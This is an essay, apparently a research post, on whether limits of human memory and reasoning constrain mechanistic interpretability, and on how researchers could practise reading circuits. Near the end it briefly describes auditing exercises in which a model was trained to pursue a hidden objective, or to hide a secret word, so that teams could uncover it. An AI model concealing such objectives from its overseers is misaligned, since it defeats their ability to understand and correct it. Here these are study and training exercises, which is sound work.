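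Both theories may be incomplete. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes work by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that familiar patterns can't account for all of chess experts' advantage. Experts also notice strategic facts, such as a "bad bishop" that is on the same colour squares as several of its own side's pawns. Two boards can share such a fact without looking alike. *Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Memory Advantages in Bridge Experts* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 52 bridge experts with 55 people who didn't play, and found that visual familiarity and abstract knowledge of the game both helped the experts recall hands of cards.

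### What is left of the first two premises

The pessimistic argument assumes that a person can hold only about four units in mind at a time. That still seems true of working memory at any one moment. SF kept no more than four groups together, and his span for letters stayed normal. But the amount he could retrieve when he needed it grew more than tenfold, and a researcher working through a mechanism may need only this ability to retrieve information, not a larger working memory.

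The gain applied only to material that fitted the code. The bridge experts' advantage likewise depended on whether the cards were sorted by suit, as players normally sort them. People can sometimes get round this limit by translating new material into material they already know how to encode. Delaney describes a memory expert, Rajan, who learned to turn ten arbitrary symbols, such as @ and #, into digits and could recall 26 symbols after eight practice sessions. Similarly, an interpretability researcher might need to learn only a translation when a new tool draws familiar circuits in a new way, but would need a new code for a new kind of circuit.

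The second premise was that to understand a mechanism, a person must hold all its interacting parts in mind at once. SF's results weaken this premise if "in mind" can mean "available within a few seconds". Retrieval does take time, though. With lists of 30 digits, SF took 1.2 seconds to point to the address of a group that Chase and Ericsson showed him, but almost 7 seconds to name the group when they pointed to an address. Finding the group before or after a given one took him 4.4 seconds if it was in the same set and 10.1 seconds if it was in another set.

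This hardly matters for a list of digits, because no digit affects another. When the parts do affect one another, the researcher still has to bring them back into working memory together, and the old limit applies. Storing the parts is also different from understanding them. Ericsson and a colleague spent 50 hours teaching a woman who knew nothing about chess to memorise positions, but Delaney notes that what she stored helped her only to put pieces back on the board, not to play.

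### A retrieval structure for a transformer

Nobody appears to have tested whether interpretability researchers use retrieval structures, or whether they would benefit from learning one. What follows is a proposal by analogy. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, processes text in a series of stages called layers, with a separate list of activations for each word at every layer. A reader could give each item in an attribution graph an address made of four cues:

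- **Layer:** early, middle or late.
- **Position:** the word at which the item is active, grouped as the start of the prompt, the key words or the last word.
- **Component type:** a feature or an attention component.
- **Known circuit role:** recognising something in the input, moving information, supplying an intermediate fact, or pushing the model towards an answer.

Three layer bands, three kinds of position, two types and four roles give 72 possible addresses. SF used 22 for his 80 digits.

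The first three cues resemble SF's arrangement, because a reader knows the layers and component types before she sees a graph, and the positions as soon as she reads the prompt. She could practise the same layout on every graph from that model. Roles are more like templates, since she has to recognise them. A template for a two-step fact lookup could have slots for the starting point, the intermediate fact and the answer. The slots would hold Dallas, Texas and Austin for one prompt, and Oakland, California and Sacramento for another.

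Templates can also mislead. Delaney cites evidence that the templates chess masters recognise first can limit how they think about a position. Similarly, a reader who recognised the two-step pattern might overlook the direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Reusing addresses could also cause mix-ups. SF sometimes recalled a group that had occupied the same address in the previous list, and a researcher might likewise recall a feature from the previous graph.

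The benefit might also be small, because the graph stays on the screen and a reader can look things up. Knowing the addresses would mainly help her keep her place among hundreds of points and compare a graph with others she read earlier. A fair trial would teach the scheme to one group of newcomers while another spent the same hours reading graphs without it. Both groups would then study new graphs, do an unrelated task for half a minute, and, without looking back at the graphs, predict what the model would do if someone suppressed a particular feature.

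## Which mechanisms can be broken into chunks

The parts of a mechanism affect one another, unlike the digits SF memorized, so researchers can't group them however they like. A pattern has to recur often enough for researchers to learn it as a chunk. It also has to be separable, meaning that they can work out what happens inside it without knowing the state of everything outside. If models consist largely of recurring, separable patterns, the pessimistic argument is much weaker.

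### Counting variables instead of items

*Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) argues that relational complexity is a better measure of how hard something is to think about than the number of items. Relational complexity is the number of variables a person must consider together in one mental step. Suppose your choice of restaurant depends only on how much money you have. Then there are two variables, the money and the restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when you have plenty of money, you have to consider three together. If hunger also makes you spend more, but only when you aren't poor, there are four. Halford and colleagues think four is about the most an adult can manage, though they call it a soft limit because studies give a range of values.

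A long task can be simple in this sense. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each involves only a running total and the next pea. Understanding the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" is a short task but a complex one, and most readers get lost because they have to work out who saw, who met and who slept at the same time.

People can stay under the limit by breaking a task into steps and doing them in sequence, which Halford and colleagues call segmentation. They can also merge several variables into one. Velocity is distance divided by time, so the relation has three variables, but a speedometer shows it as a single number. Someone who has learned to treat velocity as one variable can use it to define acceleration, and then use acceleration to define force, without considering more than four variables at once.

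However, a person can't inspect the relations inside a chunk while she treats it as one unit. A driver can't tell from the speedometer how her speed would change if she covered the same distance in less time. To work that out, she has to go back to speed, distance and time. *Planning Following Stroke*, a later application of the theory, adds that people lose access to these relations only temporarily, and that the single number is enough if only current speed matters.

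The same would apply to the boxes in an attribution graph. A reader can follow the model's steps from "Dallas" to "Austin" with only a box labelled "Texas" in between. But to predict what happens when somebody suppresses one of the several features in that box, the reader may have to look at those features individually.

### Thirty academics and a set of bar graphs

In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) used statistical interactions to look for the limit on how many variables people can process. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, extra water might help tomato plants more in sandy soil than in clay, which is a two-way interaction. If the difference between soils appears only in hot summers, the interaction is three-way. If that is true for only one variety of tomato, it is four-way. The researchers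 chose interactions because people can't interpret them one factor at a time, so participants would find it hard to split the problem into easier ones.

The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) describes a test in which 30 academics had to complete partial descriptions of interactions so that they matched bar graphs. The participants were used to data of this kind. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way problems, and on five-way problems people did no better than chance. Confidence fell as well, and a typical comment about the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

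In an earlier survey, Halford and colleagues had asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. The survey counts the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction has four variables, while the experiment counts four variables in a four-way interaction. People start to struggle at about the same point in both, so the drop after three-way interactions is better established than a limit of exactly four variables.

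One objection to the experiment is that the participants knew the statistics but not the task, and could practise it only during the experiment. After four days of practising digits, SF also thought he had reached his limit. Experience also changes how people read this kind of graph. In *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, Peebles and Ali (2015) found that the choice between bars and lines doesn't affect experts reading two-way interactions as it does novices. Halford and colleagues would probably accept this, since they hold that a major function of expertise is to supply good chunks. Their experiment deliberately made chunking difficult, so it can't show how much someone would improve with years of chunking.

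People can also use notes or algebra instead of thinking about everything simultaneously. Halford and colleagues' reply to their critics, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, discusses a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find this very hard. But if we number the days from Sunday as 1 and call tomorrow x, the puzzle becomes

x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6

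which gives x = 4, or Wednesday. The two problems have the same structure, but the algebra breaks into steps that each involve at most three numbers. The reply also describes children who had to work out an order from statements such as "a is bigger than b". They did much better when they could put blocks in a row as each statement arrived.

Mathematicians routinely prove theorems about five-dimensional spaces. Halford told the University of Queensland that people wouldn't be able to understand a five-dimensional world, which may be true if understanding it means picturing it.

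Somebody still has to find the steps. In the puzzle about days, the arithmetic is easy, but seeing that it applies is hard, because a person must grasp how the whole problem fits together before planning the steps. Halford and colleagues think that people who can't do this need to be taught the method. The first researcher to study a mechanism may therefore face a limit that her students don't.

### Six parts in a chain, and five that interact

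Halford and colleagues give a test for whether a set of facts can be simplified. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. We can split these facts into two lists, one of who played which game and one of where each game took place. Joining the lists gives exactly the same three facts. But if Mark also played soccer at the school, soccer has two locations, and joining the lists produces the false fact that John played soccer at the school. Splitting the facts in other ways also fails, so understanding these four facts requires considering person, game and place together.

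A chain is easy to break into chunks. For example, a chain might have six parts, A to F, each either on or off. B copies A, C reverses B, D copies C, E reverses D, and F copies E. There are 64 combinations of on and off, but a reader doesn't need to consider them because she can check one link at a time, and each link involves only two parts. If A is on, she finds that B is on, C and D are off, and E and F are on.

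She can also combine links. If B copies A and C reverses B, then C reverses A, and she only has to think about three parts to see this. Continuing this way, she gets "F copies A", which she can remember as one unit. She can't use that unit alone to predict what happens if somebody forces D on. She has to go back to the last two links to work out that E and F both turn off. A chain of 600 parts would take far longer to read, but no single step would be harder, so its length would create a labour limit rather than a capacity limit.

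At the other extreme is a mechanism in which five on-off features jointly determine an output, and a table with 32 lines, each filled in by a coin toss, gives the output for every combination. The first feature's role has no short description, because its effect depends on the other four. Grouping features almost never helps. A reader could treat the first two features as a single on-off unit only if their four joint states had at most two different effects. Fewer than 1 in 500 such tables allow this for any group of two, three or four features. Otherwise, the reader has to keep the whole table and look up each combination. With 20 features, the table would have more than a million lines.

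Some five-way interactions are easier to follow. Suppose the output is on exactly when an odd number of the five features are active. Flipping any feature flips the output, so the effect of each one still depends on all the others. But a person could predict the output by going through the features one at a time and remembering only whether the count of active features so far is odd or even. So the premise that a person must hold all the interacting parts in mind at once is false for some mechanisms in which every part interacts with every other. It holds only when no short rule lets a reader replace what she has already seen with a brief summary.

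The Dallas circuit looks more like the chain than the coin-toss table. Suppressing the Dallas features barely affected the "name a capital" features, so a reader can study the two branches separately before seeing how they combine to produce "Austin". However, Lindsey and colleagues got no satisfying insight from most prompts, and the circuits that researchers can describe may be unusually separable.

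### Patterns that recur inside networks

*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) also provides broader evidence that patterns recur. The researchers use the idea of chunking from psychology to search for chunks in a network's activity. They reason that training data are full of repeated patterns, so a network that has learned to predict the data should have repeated patterns in its activations.

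The researchers began with small networks that read one letter at a time, in sequences where ABCD recurred among other letters. Similar activity appeared each time ABCD did, and a simple look-up table could recover the input from the activity without error. When the researchers replaced the network's state with one from a different point in the sequence, its next prediction changed as expected. In other sequences, the pair CD meant different things in different words, and during training the networks developed extra activity patterns that distinguished these meanings. The number of patterns also grew as the researchers built longer words out of shorter ones. A person learning to read such networks would therefore need to learn more chunks for those trained on richer data.

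Wu and colleagues then turned to LLaMA-3, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. To find the chunk for "cheese", they recorded the activations each time the word appeared, calculated the average, and kept the neurons that always stayed close to it. The model's activations h belong to the chunk if

‖h_C − m_C‖² / d ≤ Δ

where h_C is the current activity of the neurons they kept, m_C is the average activity of those neurons, d is the total number of neurons in the layer, and Δ is the largest deviation allowed. In words, the chunk is present when the chosen neurons are close enough to their usual "cheese" pattern.

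This method detected "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" in new text with few errors at every layer. It also worked for the 100 most common English words, and in several models with quite different designs. It found a pattern that distinguished stories about going somewhere for food, buying it, eating it and reacting from stories that didn't follow this outline. The pattern came from 20 short stories of the first kind and 13 of the second, and it also distinguished new stories. Switching on the "cheese" pattern made LLaMA-3 more likely to write about cheese, and setting the same neurons to zero could make it avoid the word.

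Language models contain recurring patterns, and researchers can manipulate some of them one at a time. Wu and colleagues' conference slides, *Concept-guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, describe the interpretability challenge as cognitive, but the experiments tested only networks, not whether people understand a model better when they see it as chunks.

The main method also requires researchers to know what they are looking for. A second version, which needs no labels, sorted the activity in each layer into 2,000 recurring patterns as the model read Jane Austen's *Emma*. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, calls the approach an initial proof of concept and leaves patterns that span several tokens (units of text, usually words or parts of words) to future work. Wu and colleagues report that chunks detect words better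 than sparse autoencoder features do, but they compared chunks, which are patterns across many neurons, with individual features.

A reader who finds the "cheese" chunk learns that the model is representing cheese, but not how this affects the model's other representations. A reader could know thousands of chunks and still not understand a mechanism in which five of them interact.

### Predicting text worse than a small model

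People are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, the task on which the models train. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read random passages from the web and guess each token before seeing it. Their 18,530 guesses were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, then one of the strongest models, got 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, did better than every participant. Seven people kept going for about five hours and still scored only 26% to 32%.

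The comparison was slightly unfair to the participants, because tokens are often fragments of words and they hadn't studied how the models divide text. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, although this also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. Five hours of guessing is also very little practice compared with SF's 250. But today's models are far better than GPT-3, and no plausible amount of practice would let a person match them.

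A person who could run GPT-3 in her head would have scored 56%, so nobody in the experiment could simulate the whole model by intuition. People may still be able to understand its parts, just as an engineer can understand every circuit in a calculator without being able to multiply as fast as it does.

Whether the gap should worry interpretability researchers depends on its cause. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) attributes it to the amount of text that models learn from and to their better memory for that text and for what they have just read. Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion words, whereas an English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million by age 12. The model is therefore more likely to know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. It can also repeat a name exactly as it appeared thousands of words earlier.

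Neither ability has to involve a complicated mechanism. A researcher who didn't know where Elvis was born could still follow a link from Elvis features to Tupelo features. If much of a model's advantage comes from a vast number of simple links like this one, the main difficulty for researchers is the work of reading them all.

A more troubling example from Oh and Linzen is "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", which has the same nested structure as Halford's sentence about the boy. Readers slow down at "ate" because they struggle to work out its subject, but the models' predictions show little sign of this difficulty. Oh and Linzen suggest that transformers may be able to retrieve many things from memory at once. If each retrieval makes sense by itself, a person can study them one at a time. But if a model can combine many pieces of information at once, its mechanisms need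 not be limited to four variables.

### Questions that nobody can answer quickly

Some obstacles to understanding a network don't depend on human memory, such as the amount of computation needed to find a circuit. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies how hard this search is. One version of the problem is to find the smallest set of neurons that, working alone, gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. With 50 neurons there are about a million billion sets, and trying them all would take 13 days at a billion sets per second. With 100 neurons it would take about 40 trillion years.

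Adolfi and colleagues prove that there is no general shortcut, assuming a standard conjecture in computer science, by linking the problem to an older one. In a large crowd, is there a group of k people who all know one another? They show how to turn any crowd into a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. This network has a working circuit of size

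k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

exactly when the crowd contains such a group. For a group of 10, the circuit has 57 neurons. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also be a fast way to find groups of mutual acquaintances, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast method for this exists. Problems at least this hard are called NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out fast methods that guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any percentage we choose.

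The proof is about the question itself, so it covers every method, whether people or machines carry it out. Being able to read and change every neuron doesn't remove the difficulty. In a follow-up, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), the same researchers sort many such questions into hard and easy ones. These are some of them:

| What a researcher wants to find | Is there a fast general method? |
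|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that reproduces the output on one input | No, under standard conjectures |
| A small set that reproduces the output on every possible input | No, and this is harder still |
| A small set whose removal changes the output on one input | No, under standard conjectures |
| A set of any size that reproduces the output on one input, with one neuron known to be essential | Yes |
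| Neurons that are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another | Yes |

Existing tools mostly address the easier kind of question. One well-known method removes components one at a time and leaves out any whose removal makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues point out that this method works well for finding a working circuit with at least one essential part, but probably can't find circuits in which every part is essential. A published circuit may therefore include parts that the model doesn't need for the task, which slightly weakens the evidence that important mechanisms have too many parts. A reader can also spend hours trying to explain a part that does nothing important.

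The results describe the worst case. The network built from a crowd is artificial, and a trained network might have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues agree that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often disagree or find circuits that don't behave like the model. Their proofs also concern multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, although transformers contain these as components.

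Researchers can still make progress by setting less demanding goals. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model, which is fast enough to be practical. This speed is consistent with the proofs as long as the method doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses automated circuit discovery with other provable guarantees.

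These proofs are about finding a circuit, which can be much harder than reading one. Neither training nor help from AI removes the limit on the search. But once somebody has found a small circuit, a single run is enough to check that it gives the right output on a particular input. If the circuit is a chain of six parts, a newcomer can follow it in five steps.

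## Deliberate practice and the training of interpretability researchers

A researcher has to find her own explanations and tell good ones from bad, as well as follow those that other people have found. Whether practice makes her better at finding and judging explanations depends on the kind of practice. SF practiced recalling lists of digits for more than 250 hours and knew after each list whether he had been right, but a researcher could spend as long on attribution graphs and seldom find out whether she had read them correctly.

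### What counts as deliberate practice

Deliberate practice is practice designed to improve a specific part of performance, with feedback and repeated correction. The term comes from a 1993 study of violin students by K. Anders Ericsson, who had earlier worked with SF, and his colleagues Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, lists five criteria:

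- The learner has a well-defined task with a clear goal, and fully understands it.
- She can do the task by herself.
- She gets immediate feedback on each attempt, and can use it to adjust the next one.
- She can repeat the same task or similar ones.
- A teacher designs the task for her and guides how she does it.

Practice that meets the first four criteria but lacks a teacher is "purposeful practice". Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, give the example of chess players who study positions alone. They use "naive practice" for simply doing an activity, such as playing tennis with friends or doing a job as demands come in. The 1993 study also separated practice from work, which people do for external rewards, and from play, which they do for pleasure. A violinist can gain years of experience from concerts and from playing with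 friends, but in neither can she stop at a bar she got wrong and repeat it until it is right.

A teacher and a practice schedule don't guarantee improvement. Ericsson describes videos of piano students who had both but kept repeating the same sequence of keys. He also imagines a motivated student of tarot reading who does every exercise an experienced teacher assigns. She is still very unlikely to get better at predicting her clients' futures, because the cards contain no information about those futures.

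By these criteria, most interpretability research is work rather than deliberate practice. A researcher picks a prompt because her project needs it, studies the graph, writes up what she finds and moves on to a different problem.

### How much practice explains

The 1993 violinists studied at a music academy in West Berlin. The ten best, whose professors thought they might become international soloists, estimated that they had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours by age 18. Ten good students from the same department estimated 5,301 hours, and ten from the music education department estimated 3,420. Ericsson and his colleagues concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance, even among experts, and that they could explain expert performance without rare innate talent. Malcolm Gladwell's book *Outliers* turned this into a rule that 10,000 hours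 make an expert. Ericsson and Harwell reject the rule, and Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes around 25,000 hours.

In *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. This time the interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to. The least accomplished students had practiced much less than the other two groups, averaging 4,558 hours by age 18. The good students averaged 9,844 hours and the best 8,224, a difference that could easily be chance.

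The broadest evidence comes from *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014), which pooled 88 studies to estimate how much of the variance in performance, a measure of how much people differ, is associated with differences in practice. This share is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a share of 25%. A *Corrigendum* (2018) corrected the overall share to 14%. The table lists the corrected shares by field, from *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020), next to the amount of data in the 2014 version.

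| Field | Variance explained by practice | Correlations pooled | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 24% | 11 | 1,291 |
| Music | 23% | 28 | 1,259 |
| Sports | 20% | 60 | 2,633 |
| Education | 5% | 51 | 5,631 |
| Professions | 1% | 7 | 321 |

Interpretability is a profession, so the last row looks discouraging, but it is based on only 321 people. A task's predictability may be a better guide. In the 2014 version, practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency.

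These percentages describe differences between people, not how much each person improves. For example, four trainees might each predict 5 out of 20 experiments correctly before training and 15 afterward, though one needed 50 hours of practice and another 400. Their final scores are the same, so hours of practice can't explain any variation in them, even though training tripled everyone's score. Hambrick and colleagues accept that training can produce massive improvements, and cite SF as an example. They disagree with Ericsson about why some people end up better than others, which matters less for whether trained people can understand more of a model than untrained people.

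Ericsson objected that the 2014 analysis counted activities that aren't deliberate practice, such as attending lectures, training with a football team and watching sport on television. In education, 45 of the 51 correlations came from studies that never used the term in their text. Ericsson and Harwell kept only 14 correlations that met stricter criteria, and practice then explained 29% of the variance. They also corrected for measurement error, since people don't remember their past practice accurately and errors of this kind make a correlation look weaker than it is. The correction is

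corrected r = r / √(reliability of practice × reliability of performance)

where a reliability of 1 means a perfect measurement. Their average correlation was 0.54. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 it rises to 0.78, which explains 61% of the variance.

Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8 or higher. If both reliabilities are 0.8, the share falls to 46%. They also document that Ericsson once rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. Ericsson replied that his definition had always had five parts and his critics had noticed only some of them. He is right that watching television isn't deliberate practice, but his critics make a good case that he applied the definition inconsistently. Even in his own reanalysis, practice with a teacher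 predicted performance only slightly better than practice without one (correlations of 0.56 and 0.51), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for interpretability, which has few experienced teachers.

Ericsson and Harwell also argue that hours are a poor measure of practice, because an hour of concentrated problem-solving is worth more than an hour of repetition. That seems right, but it makes the theory harder to test. Hambrick and colleagues note that one of Ericsson's requirements is "full concentration", which nobody knows how to measure.

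### What else makes an expert

Players at one chess club in Buenos Aires reported needing anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours of practice to become masters. Hambrick and colleagues use this study to argue that something besides practice must matter. One candidate is general cognitive ability, which explained about 30% of the differences in how fast beginners learned a simple piano piece. Ericsson believed that this ability matters less once people have expert knowledge, but Hambrick and colleagues found support for this in only 3 of 15 relevant studies. In a study of 10,088 military personnel, the correlation between ability and job performance fell from 0.34 to 0.21 early in people's careers and then stayed about the same.

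Breadth of experience may help too. A study described by Hambrick and colleagues compared 83 Olympic or world championship medallists with 83 similar athletes who hadn't won such medals. By age 18, the medallists had trained 948 fewer hours in their main sport, had started it about a year and a half later, and had spent more time on other sports. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* that most earlier research studied young performers and performers below the highest level. Across science, music, sport and chess, they find that outstanding young performers and world-class adults are largely different people. *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (2016) reports that practice explains only 1% of the variance in performance among elite athletes, although any correlation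 shrinks when everyone in the sample is already very good.

A laboratory that wanted a few exceptional graph readers would therefore need to select people as well as train them. But none of this evidence suggests that practice would fail to improve a typical researcher's skill.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Researchers who have read hundreds of graphs will start to have hunches about them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when to trust such hunches. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions are often excellent. They expected to disagree, but found that two conditions explained most of the difference between their examples.

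The first condition is that the environment is regular, meaning it contains cues that are reliably related to what happens next. A burning building that is about to collapse probably gives early signs of it. Public information about a company is little help in predicting how its shares will do, because the price already reflects it. The cues don't have to be certain, and Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because good bets pay off over time.

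The second condition is that people have a chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which weren't in the medical literature, then turned those signs into a training course for new nurses. Interviewing experienced graph readers this way might turn their hunches into something their colleagues could check.

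Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, didn't wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An interpretability researcher can make a milder version of this mistake. If she reads the ten passages on which a feature is most active, names the feature, and then checks the name against the same passages, it will nearly always seem right.

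Confidence doesn't help to tell good intuitions from bad ones. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his confidence remained. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the pieces of a story fit together rather than on how good the evidence is. An attribution graph with tidy labels makes a very coherent story. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, warns in *My Research Process* that having too little scepticism doesn't feel like a mistake and "just feels like doing research."

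Experts can also be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. A researcher might get plenty of feedback on recognising what a feature responds to, become very good at it, and wrongly assume that she is equally good at saying what the feature does.

### How interpretability researchers learn

Nanda updated his guide for newcomers in September 2025. It has three stages:

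1. **Learn the basics, for a month at most.** Newcomers write a small transformer from scratch and learn a few core techniques. One is activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and sees what changes.
2. **Do small projects, for two to four weeks.** Each takes one to five days, and the learner then throws it away. She spends at least an hour afterwards working out what went wrong and what she would do differently.
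3. **Work up to full projects.** The learner works in sprints of one or two weeks and drops each project after its sprint unless it is going very well.

Nanda recommends ARENA, a set of coding tutorials by Callum McDougall, for the first stage. Learners fill in missing code, and tests show whether it works. This comes close to purposeful practice because it has a clear goal and immediate feedback. But the tests check whether learners can build and run the tools, and someone could pass them all without ever explaining an unfamiliar model correctly.

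Nanda sorts research skills by how long a learner waits for feedback, and advises learning the quick ones first.

| Wait for feedback | Examples of skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | writing and running experiments, interpreting a single result |
| Days | understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck |
| Weeks | choosing the next experiment, knowing when to give up on a project |
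| Months | coming up with good research ideas |

Running an experiment is a quick skill, but Nanda classes one part of interpreting it as slow: noticing when a result only appears to support a claim. A researcher needs this skill more than any other to know whether she understands a model.

The skills that take longest to learn are those researchers call taste. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda describes taste as an intuitive grasp of what good research looks like, including which problems to choose, which odd results deserve attention, and how to design experiments that separate one hypothesis from another. He thinks people can learn it by making predictions, seeing which were right, and trying again. A mentor speeds this up by providing "supervised data", which in machine learning means examples that come with the correct answer. A student can guess whether her mentor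 will like an idea and find out the same day, instead of spending months on the project.

The mentor's opinion is only a substitute for the truth, though. It is useful if the mentor learned from good feedback, but quick and confident corrections don't show that, since a tarot teacher gives them too. Nanda also warns that novices often become confident in their ideas well before they can recognise the bad ones.

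MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, offers this kind of mentoring, and Nanda runs one of its groups. The visible outcomes of such programmes, papers and jobs, don't show how much the training contributed, since mentors choose promising applicants, some of whom would have done well anyway. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Nanda found his participants strikingly better than those of six months earlier, but attributed much of the improvement to better language models, which they used for coding.

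There appears to be no published controlled study of training for interpretability researchers, so the best available check is to compare the training with Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. It partly meets the first, a regular environment, because networks contain recurring patterns, but researchers see those patterns through tools that change quickly. Chess masters need about a decade to learn their patterns, and the rules stay the same while they do. Attribution graphs of the current kind are less than two years old, and Nanda already advises newcomers against several recently popular lines of work, including small improvements to sparse autoencoders.

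The second condition is the bigger problem. In a small model, a researcher can remove a component and see the effect within minutes. But she gets much less feedback on whether her explanation is right, because several explanations can predict the same result and nobody has the correct one to compare them with. Publication doesn't settle the question, since the reviewers don't have the correct explanation either.

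### Models that come with the answer

One remedy is to practise on models whose workings somebody already knows. Tracr, a tool that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, produces such models without any training. A person writes a short program, such as one that counts how often each letter has appeared so far, and Tracr converts it into the parameters of a transformer that carries out exactly those steps. A learner who sees only the network can study it, write down how she thinks it works, and then compare her account with the program.

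But networks made this way are unnaturally tidy, and someone who practised only on them might come to expect all networks to be tidy. InterpBench, a collection of models from 2024, partly addresses this. Researchers chose a circuit for each model and then trained the network to follow it. During training they swapped activations between inputs, and penalised the network whenever its output didn't change as the chosen circuit's would. The resulting parameters look more like those of an ordinary trained network, but the circuit is still known. Researchers built Tracr and InterpBench mainly to test interpretability methods, but the same models could also be used to test people.

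Reverse-engineering puzzles are a looser kind of exercise. In 2023 ARENA began publishing small transformers trained on simple tasks, such as recognising palindromes, and invited people to work out how the models did them. The person who sets such a puzzle knows the task but did not design the method, which the model learned in training. The published solution is therefore another researcher's explanation, which may be better tested than the learner's but could still be wrong.

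In an auditing exercise, somebody plants a secret in a language model and others try to find it. Nanda suggests that newcomers practise on models that hint at a secret word but avoid saying it. In a larger exercise, reported in March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, did not.

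These exercises end with a clear result, but it shows only whether the team found the secret. A team might do that by searching the training data or asking clever questions, and learn little about the model's internals. To practise reading internals, learners would need a rule against those methods, or a task that requires them to explain how the model stores the secret as well as what it is.

### One practice cycle

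Suppose a small model has a planted circuit that continues repeated patterns. Given the letters K P M K, the model outputs P, because P followed K the first time. The learner can see five active parts, A to E. After half an hour she writes that A marks each letter with the letter before it, B finds the place marked K, and C copies the letter from that place. She thinks D and E do nothing important.

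**Predict.** For each part, she writes down the probability that removing it will change the model's answer on most of 20 similar prompts. To remove a part, she replaces its output with the average of that output over many unrelated prompts, so it no longer carries information about the current prompt.

**Test and score.** She runs the five experiments, which takes a few minutes, and scores each prediction with

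(p − x)²

where p is her probability and x is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade weather forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Part removed | Her probability of a change | Did the answer change? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| C | 0.7 | no | 0.49 |
| D | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |
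| E | 0.1 | yes | 0.81 |

Her average is 0.28. If she had known nothing and written 0.5 every time, she would have scored 0.25, which is a better score. She was right about three of the five parts, but her score is poor because she was so sure about E and got it wrong.

The rule rewards honesty about uncertainty. If she thinks a change is 70% likely and writes 0.7, she can expect a score of 0.21. If she exaggerates and writes 1, she can expect a worse score of 0.30.

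She then revises her explanation, starting with the two large errors. She finds that A uses E's output, so E probably supplies the positions A needs to tell which letter comes before which. Removing C did no harm even though C is clearly copying the right letter, so another part, most likely D, may be able to do the same job.

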